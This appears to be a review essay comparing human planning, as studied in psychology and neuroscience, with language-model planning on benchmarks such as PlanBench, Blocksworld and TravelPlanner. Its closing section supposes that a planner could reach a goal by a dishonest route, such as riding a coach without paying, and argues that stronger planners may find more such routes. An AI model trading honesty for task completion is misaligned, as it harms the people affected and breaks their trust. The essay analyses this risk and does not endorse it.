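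$$\pi(a) \propto \exp(U(a)/T)$$

where $U(a)$ is the score and $T$ sets how random the choice is. The table shows how much of the variation between games each model explained. Noise in the human judgements limits even a perfect model to about 82%:

| Model used to simulate the game | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 47% |
| One move of lookahead | 81% |
| About five moves of lookahead | 65% |
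| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |

The spread of the judgements suggests each person imagined only about six games. Suppose a fair game counts as 1 if the first player wins and −1 if the second player does, with no draws. If people each imagine $k$ games and report the average, their answers will have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$. This is about 0.41 for six games, so people should disagree quite a lot. The estimate assumes the imagined games are independent, and people's answers could also vary for other reasons.

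When 302 people played 40 of these games and tic-tac-toe itself, one move of lookahead again described their play best. It accounted for most of the moves in 32 of the 41 games. Deeper search described the moves about as well towards the end of a game, when there were fewer options to consider.

These results count against the idea that people need a deep search to plan, but they don't show that people avoid rollouts. In this model, people judge a new game by playing it through in their heads with little thought about each move, and that is still a rollout. The model's formula for choosing a move is also the exponential weighting from planning as inference, with a uniform prior over moves. A conditioned model could produce the same probabilities without scoring each move, so we can't tell from the moves alone which method people use.

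Collins and colleagues found that leaving defence out of the score made their model worse at predicting people's moves. The importance of blocking counts against simple conditioning on a win, because assuming that we will win makes the opponent's mistakes more likely in the imagined game, and blocking then seems less necessary. A conditioned model could learn to block from records of people who defended well, but the participants had no experience of these particular games.

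### When a loss ends the search

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, looked for signs that people abandon a line of thought partway through. They gave 46 people a network of six states with two possible moves from each. Every move gained or lost money, and participants had to plan sequences of two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 possible sequences. On half the trials, participants had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out.

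Some of the best sequences began with a large loss that led to a larger gain. Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70. If a person stops looking ahead after the loss half the time, the average value they calculate is −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0. A safe route worth 20 would then look better, although it earns 50 less.

Participants did seem to plan like this. In 77% of choices, a model of complete search gave the higher value to the move the participant made. The figure was 91% for the best model, which could stop searching early. Under that model, an estimated 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than elsewhere. They did this as much when it cost them money as when it cost them nothing.

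A generative model might explain these choices without a search. If it were trained on the behaviour of people who dislike losses, it would give a lower prior probability to any route with a large loss. In the simplest case, the penalty would be the same whatever came after the loss. Huys and colleagues tested an equivalent explanation, in which people just count losses more heavily than gains. Participants did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily, but allowing the search to stop early still improved the researchers' model. This is good evidence that people examined the moves in order, although a more complicated set of habits could produce the same pattern.

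The experiment also supports the commenter who stressed older drives. Huys and colleagues describe the response to losses as Pavlovian, meaning a reflex that occurs regardless of its consequences. Such a reflex can determine which futures a person considers, whatever goal they have chosen. But losing money in an experiment is only a rough substitute for hunger or a loss of status.

Participants were also drawn to places that had been good in the past. One move lost participants 20 but normally led to a large gain. They still chose it about 40% of the time when it was their last move, even though no gain could follow and the other move would have gained them 20. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, a later study, confirmed that people stop searching after large losses but did not find a strong attraction to previously good places. The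 evidence for interrupted search is therefore more reliable than the evidence for learned attraction.

### Thinking time and imagined paths

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a network to choose when to plan. It had to find a hidden goal in a small maze and then return to it as often as possible within 20 seconds. Before each move, it could run a rollout, which simulated up to eight moves sampled from its own policy and predicted where they would lead. It used the result to adjust what it did next. A real move took 400 milliseconds and a rollout took 120, so a rollout was useful only if it later saved more time than it took.

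The trained network used rollouts on about 30% of its turns, mostly at the start of a route and far from the goal. Ninety-four people who played the same game also thought longest in those situations, but the match was weak. The network's probability of choosing a rollout had an average correlation of 0.19 with people's thinking time, compared with 0.27 for distance to the goal. Controlling for distance reduced the network's correlation to 0.07, which corresponds to about half a per cent of the variation.

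People could also think longer about distant goals if they were refining a whole route over several rounds, as Diffuser does. Jensen and colleagues gave their network only one way to plan, using rollouts, so the experiment doesn't show whether another method would have matched people better. The rollouts also come from a policy that already tends to head for the goal, so the network is a hybrid in which learned behaviour generates a path and simulation checks it.

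Studies of rats are similarly ambiguous. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places. While the rat stands still, these cells can fire in quick succession, in the same order as if it were running along a path, which is known as replay. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that these sequences often trace a path from the rat's current position to a goal it remembers.

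Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings of rats that had to keep returning to a home location in a changing maze. The replayed paths avoided the current walls more often than chance, and reached the home location more often than other places. When a rat knew the goal, it was more likely to take the first step of a replayed path if that path led home. If a rat replayed several paths before moving, the later ones were more likely to lead home than the first.

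Conditioning on the goal and rollouts from a policy that already favours it would both produce paths that lead to the goal. Replays that don't reach home are more informative, because a rat that conditioned perfectly on reaching home wouldn't generate them. However, they could also come from imperfect conditioning or have nothing to do with planning. To treat them as evidence of rollouts, we would need to know that a failed replay makes the rat less likely to take that path. The recordings suggest this, but the rat might have chosen a direction before the replay began.

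*Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* reports that rats represented alternative paths in proportion to their relative value, and that these representations predicted later choices. Sampling paths from a distribution weighted by value would produce this pattern, but so would a search that spent more time on promising paths. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* found that people's replay during decisions was stronger when they had more to gain from using a model of the task. This links replay to planning but doesn't show whether people plan by conditioning or by rollouts.

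Replay casts doubt on Millidge's premise that simulation is slow. If a rollout of eight moves takes 120 milliseconds, as Jensen and colleagues assumed, a person could imagine several routes through a familiar place in one second. Working out a new chess variation is much slower. The limit on sequential thought may therefore depend on how well we know the situation.

### Which options come to mind?

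In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. The best players found better moves than other strong players but did not seem to look much further ahead. After seeing a position for a few seconds, they could also rebuild it far more accurately. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks.

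*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) explains how recognition can suggest a move. In a later version of the theory, players remember typical arrangements of pieces together with the moves that usually go with them. According to the paper, players look ahead by using this recognition to generate candidate moves, imagining the replies to each one, and judging the resulting positions.

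Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, say there is still an important debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues' results suggest that recognising patterns helps players look ahead. Their more skilled players were better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game, which may have let them evaluate more positions in the same time. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found that players think longer when more thought is likely to improve their move. This fits the idea that people search when recognition isn't enough, though players may use the extra time in other ways.

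Gary Klein found a similar two-step process outside games. In interviews from the 1980s, experienced fire commanders said they seldom compared options. They recognised the type of fire, thought of a typical response, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or tried the next one that came to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Recognising the fire and thinking of a response resembles sampling from a model trained on past fires, and imagining the response is a rollout of a single candidate. Interviews are limited evidence, because people can't always report how an idea came to them.

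*Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) tested the first step in nine experiments with 3,972 people. Options came to mind partly because they had been valuable in the past, even when that value was irrelevant to the present decision. People then thought more carefully about the few options that had come to mind and chose according to what mattered for that decision.

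If people conditioned fully on their present goal, the first options they thought of would already suit it. Suppose a visitor's favourite walk is the river path, which has flooded today. A model that conditions on the flood won't generate the river path as an option. But if the results of Morris and colleagues carry over to walks, the river path will still tend to come to mind, and the visitor will have to reject it.

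People therefore seem to generate options from something like a prior that favours past successes, then use the present goal mainly to choose among them. Lu and colleagues' best diffusion planner also generated plans without guidance and used a separate network to pick one. People probably don't separate the two steps completely. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that we don't start by listing everything we could do, such as standing on our heads. The goal must restrict the options to some extent, and the review suggests that people may evaluate options while generating them.

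### Predictive maps

People might also avoid rollouts by remembering where each choice usually leads. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often one can expect to visit each state $s'$ after starting from state $s$, with later visits counting for less. If $M(s,s')$ is this number and $R(s')$ is the reward at $s'$, the value of the starting state is

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

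If we ignore the discount, a predictive map for the 100 recorded walks would store 0.50 for reaching the museum after a right turn and 0.10 after a left turn. A visitor who wants to see the museum can compare these numbers without imagining either route. If they want the market instead, they can use the numbers stored for the market.

The map goes out of date when the town changes. Suppose roadworks close both the hill path and the lane, so the museum can no longer be reached from the right-hand street. The map still contains 0.50 until the visitor updates it, so a visitor who relies on it turns right, while one who imagines each route with the closures in mind turns left.

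In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad and colleagues tested how people adjust to changes in rewards and in routes. Participants first learned which sequences of states led to which rewards. Then either the rewards changed or the middle states began to lead somewhere else. Participants saw the change without going back to the start, and then had to choose again from the start. They adjusted better to new rewards than to new routes, as we would expect if they used a predictive map.

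A generative model conditioned on a goal could show the same difference, because it can take a new target without retraining but might need retraining when the routes change. The result therefore doesn't distinguish predictive maps from conditioning. It is harder to explain with full rollouts alone, because they should handle both changes about equally well once the person has learned them. But people also adjusted to the new routes to some extent, which a fixed map can't do. They may have simulated the new routes when they had to choose, or used replay to update their map beforehand.

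## What would it take to match human planning?

People seem to plan by thinking of a few options and simulating them briefly. They can also take on new goals, ask for missing information and abandon a plan that isn't working. As of late 2026, the best language models solve many formal planning problems about as well as specialised planning programs. In tests, language models are less reliable at checking the situation before they act and at recognising that a goal is impossible, and they still do worse than people on some visual puzzles. The strongest models write out long chains of reasoning, and their developers train them by reinforcement learning, so their success isn't evidence that conditioning alone is enough.

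### Six abilities and how to test them

| Ability | A test |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a new goal | Set a goal that never occurred in training |
| Dividing a long task into subgoals | Make the task longer while keeping each step easy |
| Noticing that a plan is failing and repairing it | Change something partway through without announcing it |
| Acting to gain information | Hide a fact that the plan depends on, but let the planner look it up |
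| Deciding how long to think | Mix easy and hard problems, and charge for thinking time |
| Keeping to a stated value | Offer a route to the goal that violates the value |

Conditioning a model once on a new goal can produce a plan for it if the model generalises well. The other abilities also require something to decide what to condition on next, when to check the result and when to stop.

### A controller that learns what to condition on

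Millidge suggests that the prefrontal cortex does this job and learns by reinforcement how to use the brain's world model. He compares it to a controller that learns what prompts to give a language model. The controller could add two long numbers by prompting the language model to add one column at a time and storing each digit and carry itself, so the language model doesn't have to retain anything between prompts.

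We can write this as a loop:

$$c_t \sim \pi(c \mid m_t), \qquad x_t \sim p(x \mid c_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, c_t, x_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is what the controller has in memory, $c_t$ is the condition it chooses, and $x_t$ is what the world model $p$ generates. The function $f$ updates the memory. The world model learns from ordinary data, but there is no data on which condition the controller should have chosen, and a good choice may not help until many steps later. The controller $\pi$ therefore learns from the reward at the end.

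This proposal allows for search. A controller could learn to request two options and a prediction of what would follow from each, then compare the predictions. But the proposal is hard to test, because a flexible enough controller could learn almost any way of planning.

### Planning a trip

Suppose a traveller in another city wants to visit the museum. The traveller's world model has learned how people usually make the journey, and the controller adds one condition at a time:

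| Condition added | Fast train | Slow train | Coach | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Travel on Saturday, when there are no flights | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Spend at most €50, when the fast train costs €80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The railway has cancelled the slow train | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With exact conditioning, adding the three conditions in any order, or all at once, would give the same result. The traveller adds them one at a time because they come up at different times. The budget matters only when the traveller sees the price of the fast train, and news of the cancellation comes at the station.

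The controller needs memory once a plan has to meet two conditions. If it drops the date when it adds the budget, a cheap flight on the wrong date could come back into the plan. It also has to record what the traveller has already done. If the traveller has paid €45 for the slow train, only €5 of the budget is left.

The traveller checks the plan against the current timetable before buying the ticket, checks again at the station, and checks a third time after thinking of the coach. The coach costs €30, so it fits the budget if the railway refunds the ticket immediately. If the refund takes a week, no plan meets all the conditions.

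Conditioning handles this last case badly, because a trained network will still produce something when the target can't be met, perhaps a coach trip for €5. A zero probability of meeting the target would be a useful warning, but a network that samples directly from the conditioned distribution doesn't have to calculate that probability. The controller needs to check separately whether the target can be met. If it can't, the controller can ask the traveller which condition to relax.

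### From PlanBench to competition problems

The best evidence on new goals comes from formal planning problems, where software can check every step. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on problems like those used in competitions between planning programs. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks, lifting one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it.

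PlanBench also contains disguised problems, with misleading words or random strings in place of the names of actions and relations. The renaming makes no difference to a planning program, but it prevents a language model from relying on training text about picking up and stacking blocks.

The next round of tests, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), included o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the share of small Blocksworld problems that each system solved, with three to five blocks and plans of up to 16 steps:

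| Planner | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8% | – |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| People | 78% | – |

The human score comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), in which 50 people each tried one problem. Of the 39 who found a valid plan, 35 found one that was as short as possible. A companion study of the same name (2023) reports that the other 11 all wrote plans with an impossible step. With so few people, the true success rate could be from about 65% to 87%, but o1-preview already scored above that range.

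The model o1-preview did worse on longer problems, solving 23.6% of 110 that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved all the small problems in about a quarter of a second each.

By 2025, these small problems had become easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of which were disguised. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on its own and 91.6% with a pipeline built around PDDL, the formal language that planning programs use.

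Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planning program in the comparison, had 30 minutes per task:

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
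|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, but only in four of the eight domains. In the other four, it solved 141 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, so recognising the puzzle can't explain most of its success. This is strong evidence that a language model can reach goals it has never seen, at least when the prompt states all the rules. However, any valid plan counted as a success, and Corrêa and colleagues note that planning programs are still much better at finding the shortest one.

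Familiar words still help when a model's output is limited. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) limited a model's output to 2,048 tokens and gradually renamed the relations in Blocksworld. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the problems stayed the same. In a separate study, Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning on tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Long reasoning may therefore make up for missing word associations, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

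People still do better than models on some visual puzzles. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rotating pipes to connect them, trapping a moving cat, and untangling ropes, with each action chosen one at a time based on pictures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.8% of these planning tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.8%, and GPT-5.5 in 8%. On the easier half, Astra scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%. Perception may account for part of the gap, since the models also made many mistakes when answering questions about similar pictures.

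### What written reasoning adds

A language model without written reasoning has to start its plan immediately. A reasoning model can first write down a candidate plan, work out where each step leads, reject the plan and try another. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

This resembles Millidge's loop, with the text written so far serving as the memory. The main difference is that one network is both the controller and the world model, and reinforcement learning changes both. Each new word is still a sample conditioned on the prompt and the preceding text, but the text as a whole can describe a search, or a recipe that needs no search. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks.

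Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably caused the jump from 20 solved tasks with GPT-4.1 to 205 with GPT-5. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so we need experiments that change one thing at a time.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small open models in three ways. The models answered directly, reasoned in writing first, or kept files listing which states they had visited, which were dead ends and which they had yet to explore. The results fitted a statistical model with two separate abilities:

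$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ measure a language model's abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ measure how much a question demands of each, and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The first ability is keeping track of actions, such as whether a traveller can board a train and where it goes. The second is recognising what is reachable and what every successful plan must include, for example that every route to the museum crosses the river.

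Written reasoning and larger models improved the tracking of actions but had little effect on the second ability. The formula multiplies the two probabilities, so the chance of a correct answer can't exceed the lower one. If the probability is 0.6 for tracking and 0.3 for the second ability, the chance of a correct answer is 0.18, and perfect tracking would raise it only to 0.3.

Seven of the eight models that could use files properly were no more accurate overall when they kept files for a search than when they reasoned in writing. These models had at most 27 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

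Search helped much more when a program carried it out. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by following links through a network of facts. They kept the model and scoring the same and changed only how links were chosen. One version took the link with the best immediate score, another used beam search to keep several partial routes, and the third simulated what followed from each link.

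The versions without lookahead often chose attractive links that led nowhere, and they rarely recovered. Simulation reduced these mistakes and made recovery more common. All three versions did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when the researchers forced a bad one, so the difference came mainly from the first decision. A small model with a full tree search often beat GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

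Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning isn't planning, but they define reasoning as picking the best next step from a local score. A model that writes about later steps before choosing doesn't fit this definition. Their program also knew exactly where each link led, whereas a traveller with an old timetable would not.

Training can improve a model's understanding more than its planning. Ge and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on questions about pictures rose from 14% to 52%, but its success at planning rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%.

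### Dividing a long task

A planner can also condition on the goal and fill in the route from coarse to fine. In *Long-Horizon Visual Planning with Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Predictors*, Pertsch, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict what might lie halfway between two given states. It first predicts the midpoint between the start and the goal, then the midpoint of each half, and so on. Eight rounds divide the route into $2^8 = 256$ pieces. The planner samples several candidates for each midpoint and keeps the one with the lowest estimated travel cost, so it combines conditioning with search.

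They tested this on an agent that had to find its way through a building using camera images:

| Method | Success, 9 rooms | Success, 25 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, given the goal | 45% | 7% |
| Search over rollouts | 84% | 26% |
| Conditioned on the goal, predicted from start to finish | 91% | 14% |
| Conditioned on the goal, midpoints first | 93% | 82% |

In the larger building, conditioning on the goal did worse than search when the model predicted the route in order. Predicting midpoints first helped much more than choosing them one level at a time, since optimising the whole route at once still succeeded 79% of the time.

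The halfway point in time isn't always a useful subgoal. To get through a locked door, for instance, a planner must first get the key, and that step may not come halfway through the plan. Karthikeyan and Pant's planner, which generates its own subgoals, averaged 52.3% on missions harder than any it was trained on, compared with 18.2% for Decision Transformer, which received the goal positions from the simulator.

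In a separate test, the agent had to open doors in a given order. The planner's success rate fell from 35.2% to 15.6% when it predicted only actions, without goals and states. Decision Transformer scored 40.8% because the simulator gave it the goals in the right order. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the subgoals.

A plan's length alone can cause failures. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, on Sokoban puzzles with one box in a straight corridor. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction, but accuracy declined when the corridor required more than about 25 moves. A small chance of losing count at each step would build up over a long corridor, as prediction errors do in a long rollout.

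This seems to conflict with the valid 200-step plans that Corrêa and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the models failed here at least partly because they miscounted. A corridor appears in the prompt as a row of identical blank spaces, and the answer must contain exactly the right number of moves, whereas every object in a competition task has a name. Connecting the models to a planning program also helped only modestly, as we would expect if they sometimes gave it a corridor of the wrong length.

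### Checking the plan against the world

PlanBench includes a simple test of plan repair. The prompt describes a plan and an unexpected change partway through, and the model has to write a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded 48.1% of the time. But because the prompt describes the change, the test doesn't measure whether the model would notice it.

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) let models act step by step and check the current state at any time, but any impossible action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but no model solved more than 40% when acting step by step.

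Acting step by step should not have been harder than writing a whole plan, because an agent could ask for the full description, write the same plan as before and carry it out within the limit on the number of calls. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most failures came from attempting an impossible action. Giving them a memory for reflections or a critic to review their actions did not help.

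The agents could have worked out everything from the initial description, so this experiment tests how well they check a plan more than how well they search for hidden facts. A traveller who has to ask whether a ticket is refundable faces a harder problem, because they can't work that out from the timetable.

The models also recognised that a task had no solution in fewer than 10% of attempts at unsolvable tasks, although they almost never gave up on a solvable one. In 2024, o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems and wrote a full but impossible plan for 54%. The tasks and models differ too much for these figures to show a trend. One of the four models in the 2026 study, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is well behind the best current models, so newer ones may do better.

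Huang and colleagues found that a network can contain information about a mistake without using it. Probes that used a model's activations to classify proposed answers as valid or invalid were right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time.

An external checker is a more reliable solution where the rules are known. In *LLM-Modulo* systems, a language model proposes plans and a program tests them, so that only valid plans get through. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) treats reasoning models as better generators for such a system, but warns that they still make mistakes. People seem to plan in a similar way, generating options and then evaluating them. But a checker can only test what its rules cover, so it could approve a plan that relies on a cancelled train if nobody has entered the cancellation.

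### Deciding how long to think

Suppose the museum visitor has thought of the seven-block route over the hill. If the next plan that comes to mind has a 5/26 chance of being the five-block lane, thinking once more saves an average of

$$2 \times \frac{5}{26} \approx 0.38 \text{ blocks}$$

Further thinking is worthwhile if it takes less effort than walking 0.38 blocks. Once the visitor has found the lane, more thinking gains nothing. To work this out, a planner has to estimate its chance of finding a better plan. Chess players seem to do this, among other things, when they spend longer on positions where more thought helps.

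Reasoning models adjust how much they write to the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more when the names were random, and o1-preview generally wrote more for longer plans until the length of its reasoning levelled off, perhaps because of a limit set by OpenAI. But writing more on harder problems doesn't show that the amount was right. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that elaborate prompting strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, with no clear gain. The planning tests described here don't penalize long reasoning, so a model can score well even if most of its reasoning is wasted.

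### Longer tasks with many constraints

Travel planning tests several of the six abilities together. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, the planner must produce a complete multi-day itinerary that meets up to 13 constraints, such as staying within a budget and following the accommodation's rules. A plan fails if it breaks any of them. If a planner met each of 13 constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, $0.9^{13}$, or about 25%, of its plans would pass.

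According to *TREK* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6% of the time. Dividing the work among several agents helps. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) introduces a hierarchy of planning agents that passed 36.8% of the hardest requests, compared with 2.1% for a single agent that alternated between reasoning and using tools.

In newer benchmarks, the traveller's situation can change. *Trip+* (2026) contains 153 conversations in which an agent can propose a plan, ask a question or report that no solution exists. Some conversations include disruptions that require a new plan, much like the cancelled train. The agents often produced feasible trips that no longer matched the traveller's earlier requests. *TRIP-Bench* (2026) similarly found that strong models struggled to keep to overall constraints during long interactions, though reinforcement learning on whole conversations improved the results.

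These failures look like memory problems. In the trip example, this would be like the agent adding the new condition and losing an old one. A larger world model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the controller determines which conditions continue to apply.

### Keeping to a value when it gets in the way

Suppose the railway won't refund the ticket today, and the traveller could get on the coach without paying. This plan reaches the museum within the budget, but it is dishonest. We can include honesty as a penalty $k$ on plans that violate it:

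$$p(\tau \mid \text{goal, value}) \propto p(\tau)\exp(R(\tau) - k\,v(\tau))$$

Here $v(\tau)$ is 1 if the plan is dishonest and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dishonest trip to the museum has a return of 3, staying at home has a return of 0, and the two start out equally probable. With a penalty of 2, the model chooses the trip 73% of the time. A penalty of 5 reduces this to 12%, but raising the trip's return to 6 brings it back to 73%, so a value that works only as a fixed penalty can be outweighed by a large enough return.

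If honesty is a strict constraint, the dishonest trip has a probability of zero however high the stakes. But then no plan gets the traveller to the museum, so they have to stay at home or find more money. A planner that keeps to its values must therefore be able to recognise and report that it can't reach the goal, which the agents in the 2026 tests rarely did.

A generated video can end at the goal but break the rules for reaching it. Ge and colleagues tested seven video models on their planning puzzles. The videos ended in the required arrangement up to 35.2% of the time, but none of the 1,890 videos passed every check on how the scene got there.

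Software could make those checks, as it can check a budget. Judging honesty is harder, and success on planning tests is weak evidence that a model would stay honest when a lie would finish the task. Better planning could make violations more common, because a planner that considers more routes will find more dishonest ones, and a penalty rules them out only if it outweighs the benefit of dishonesty.
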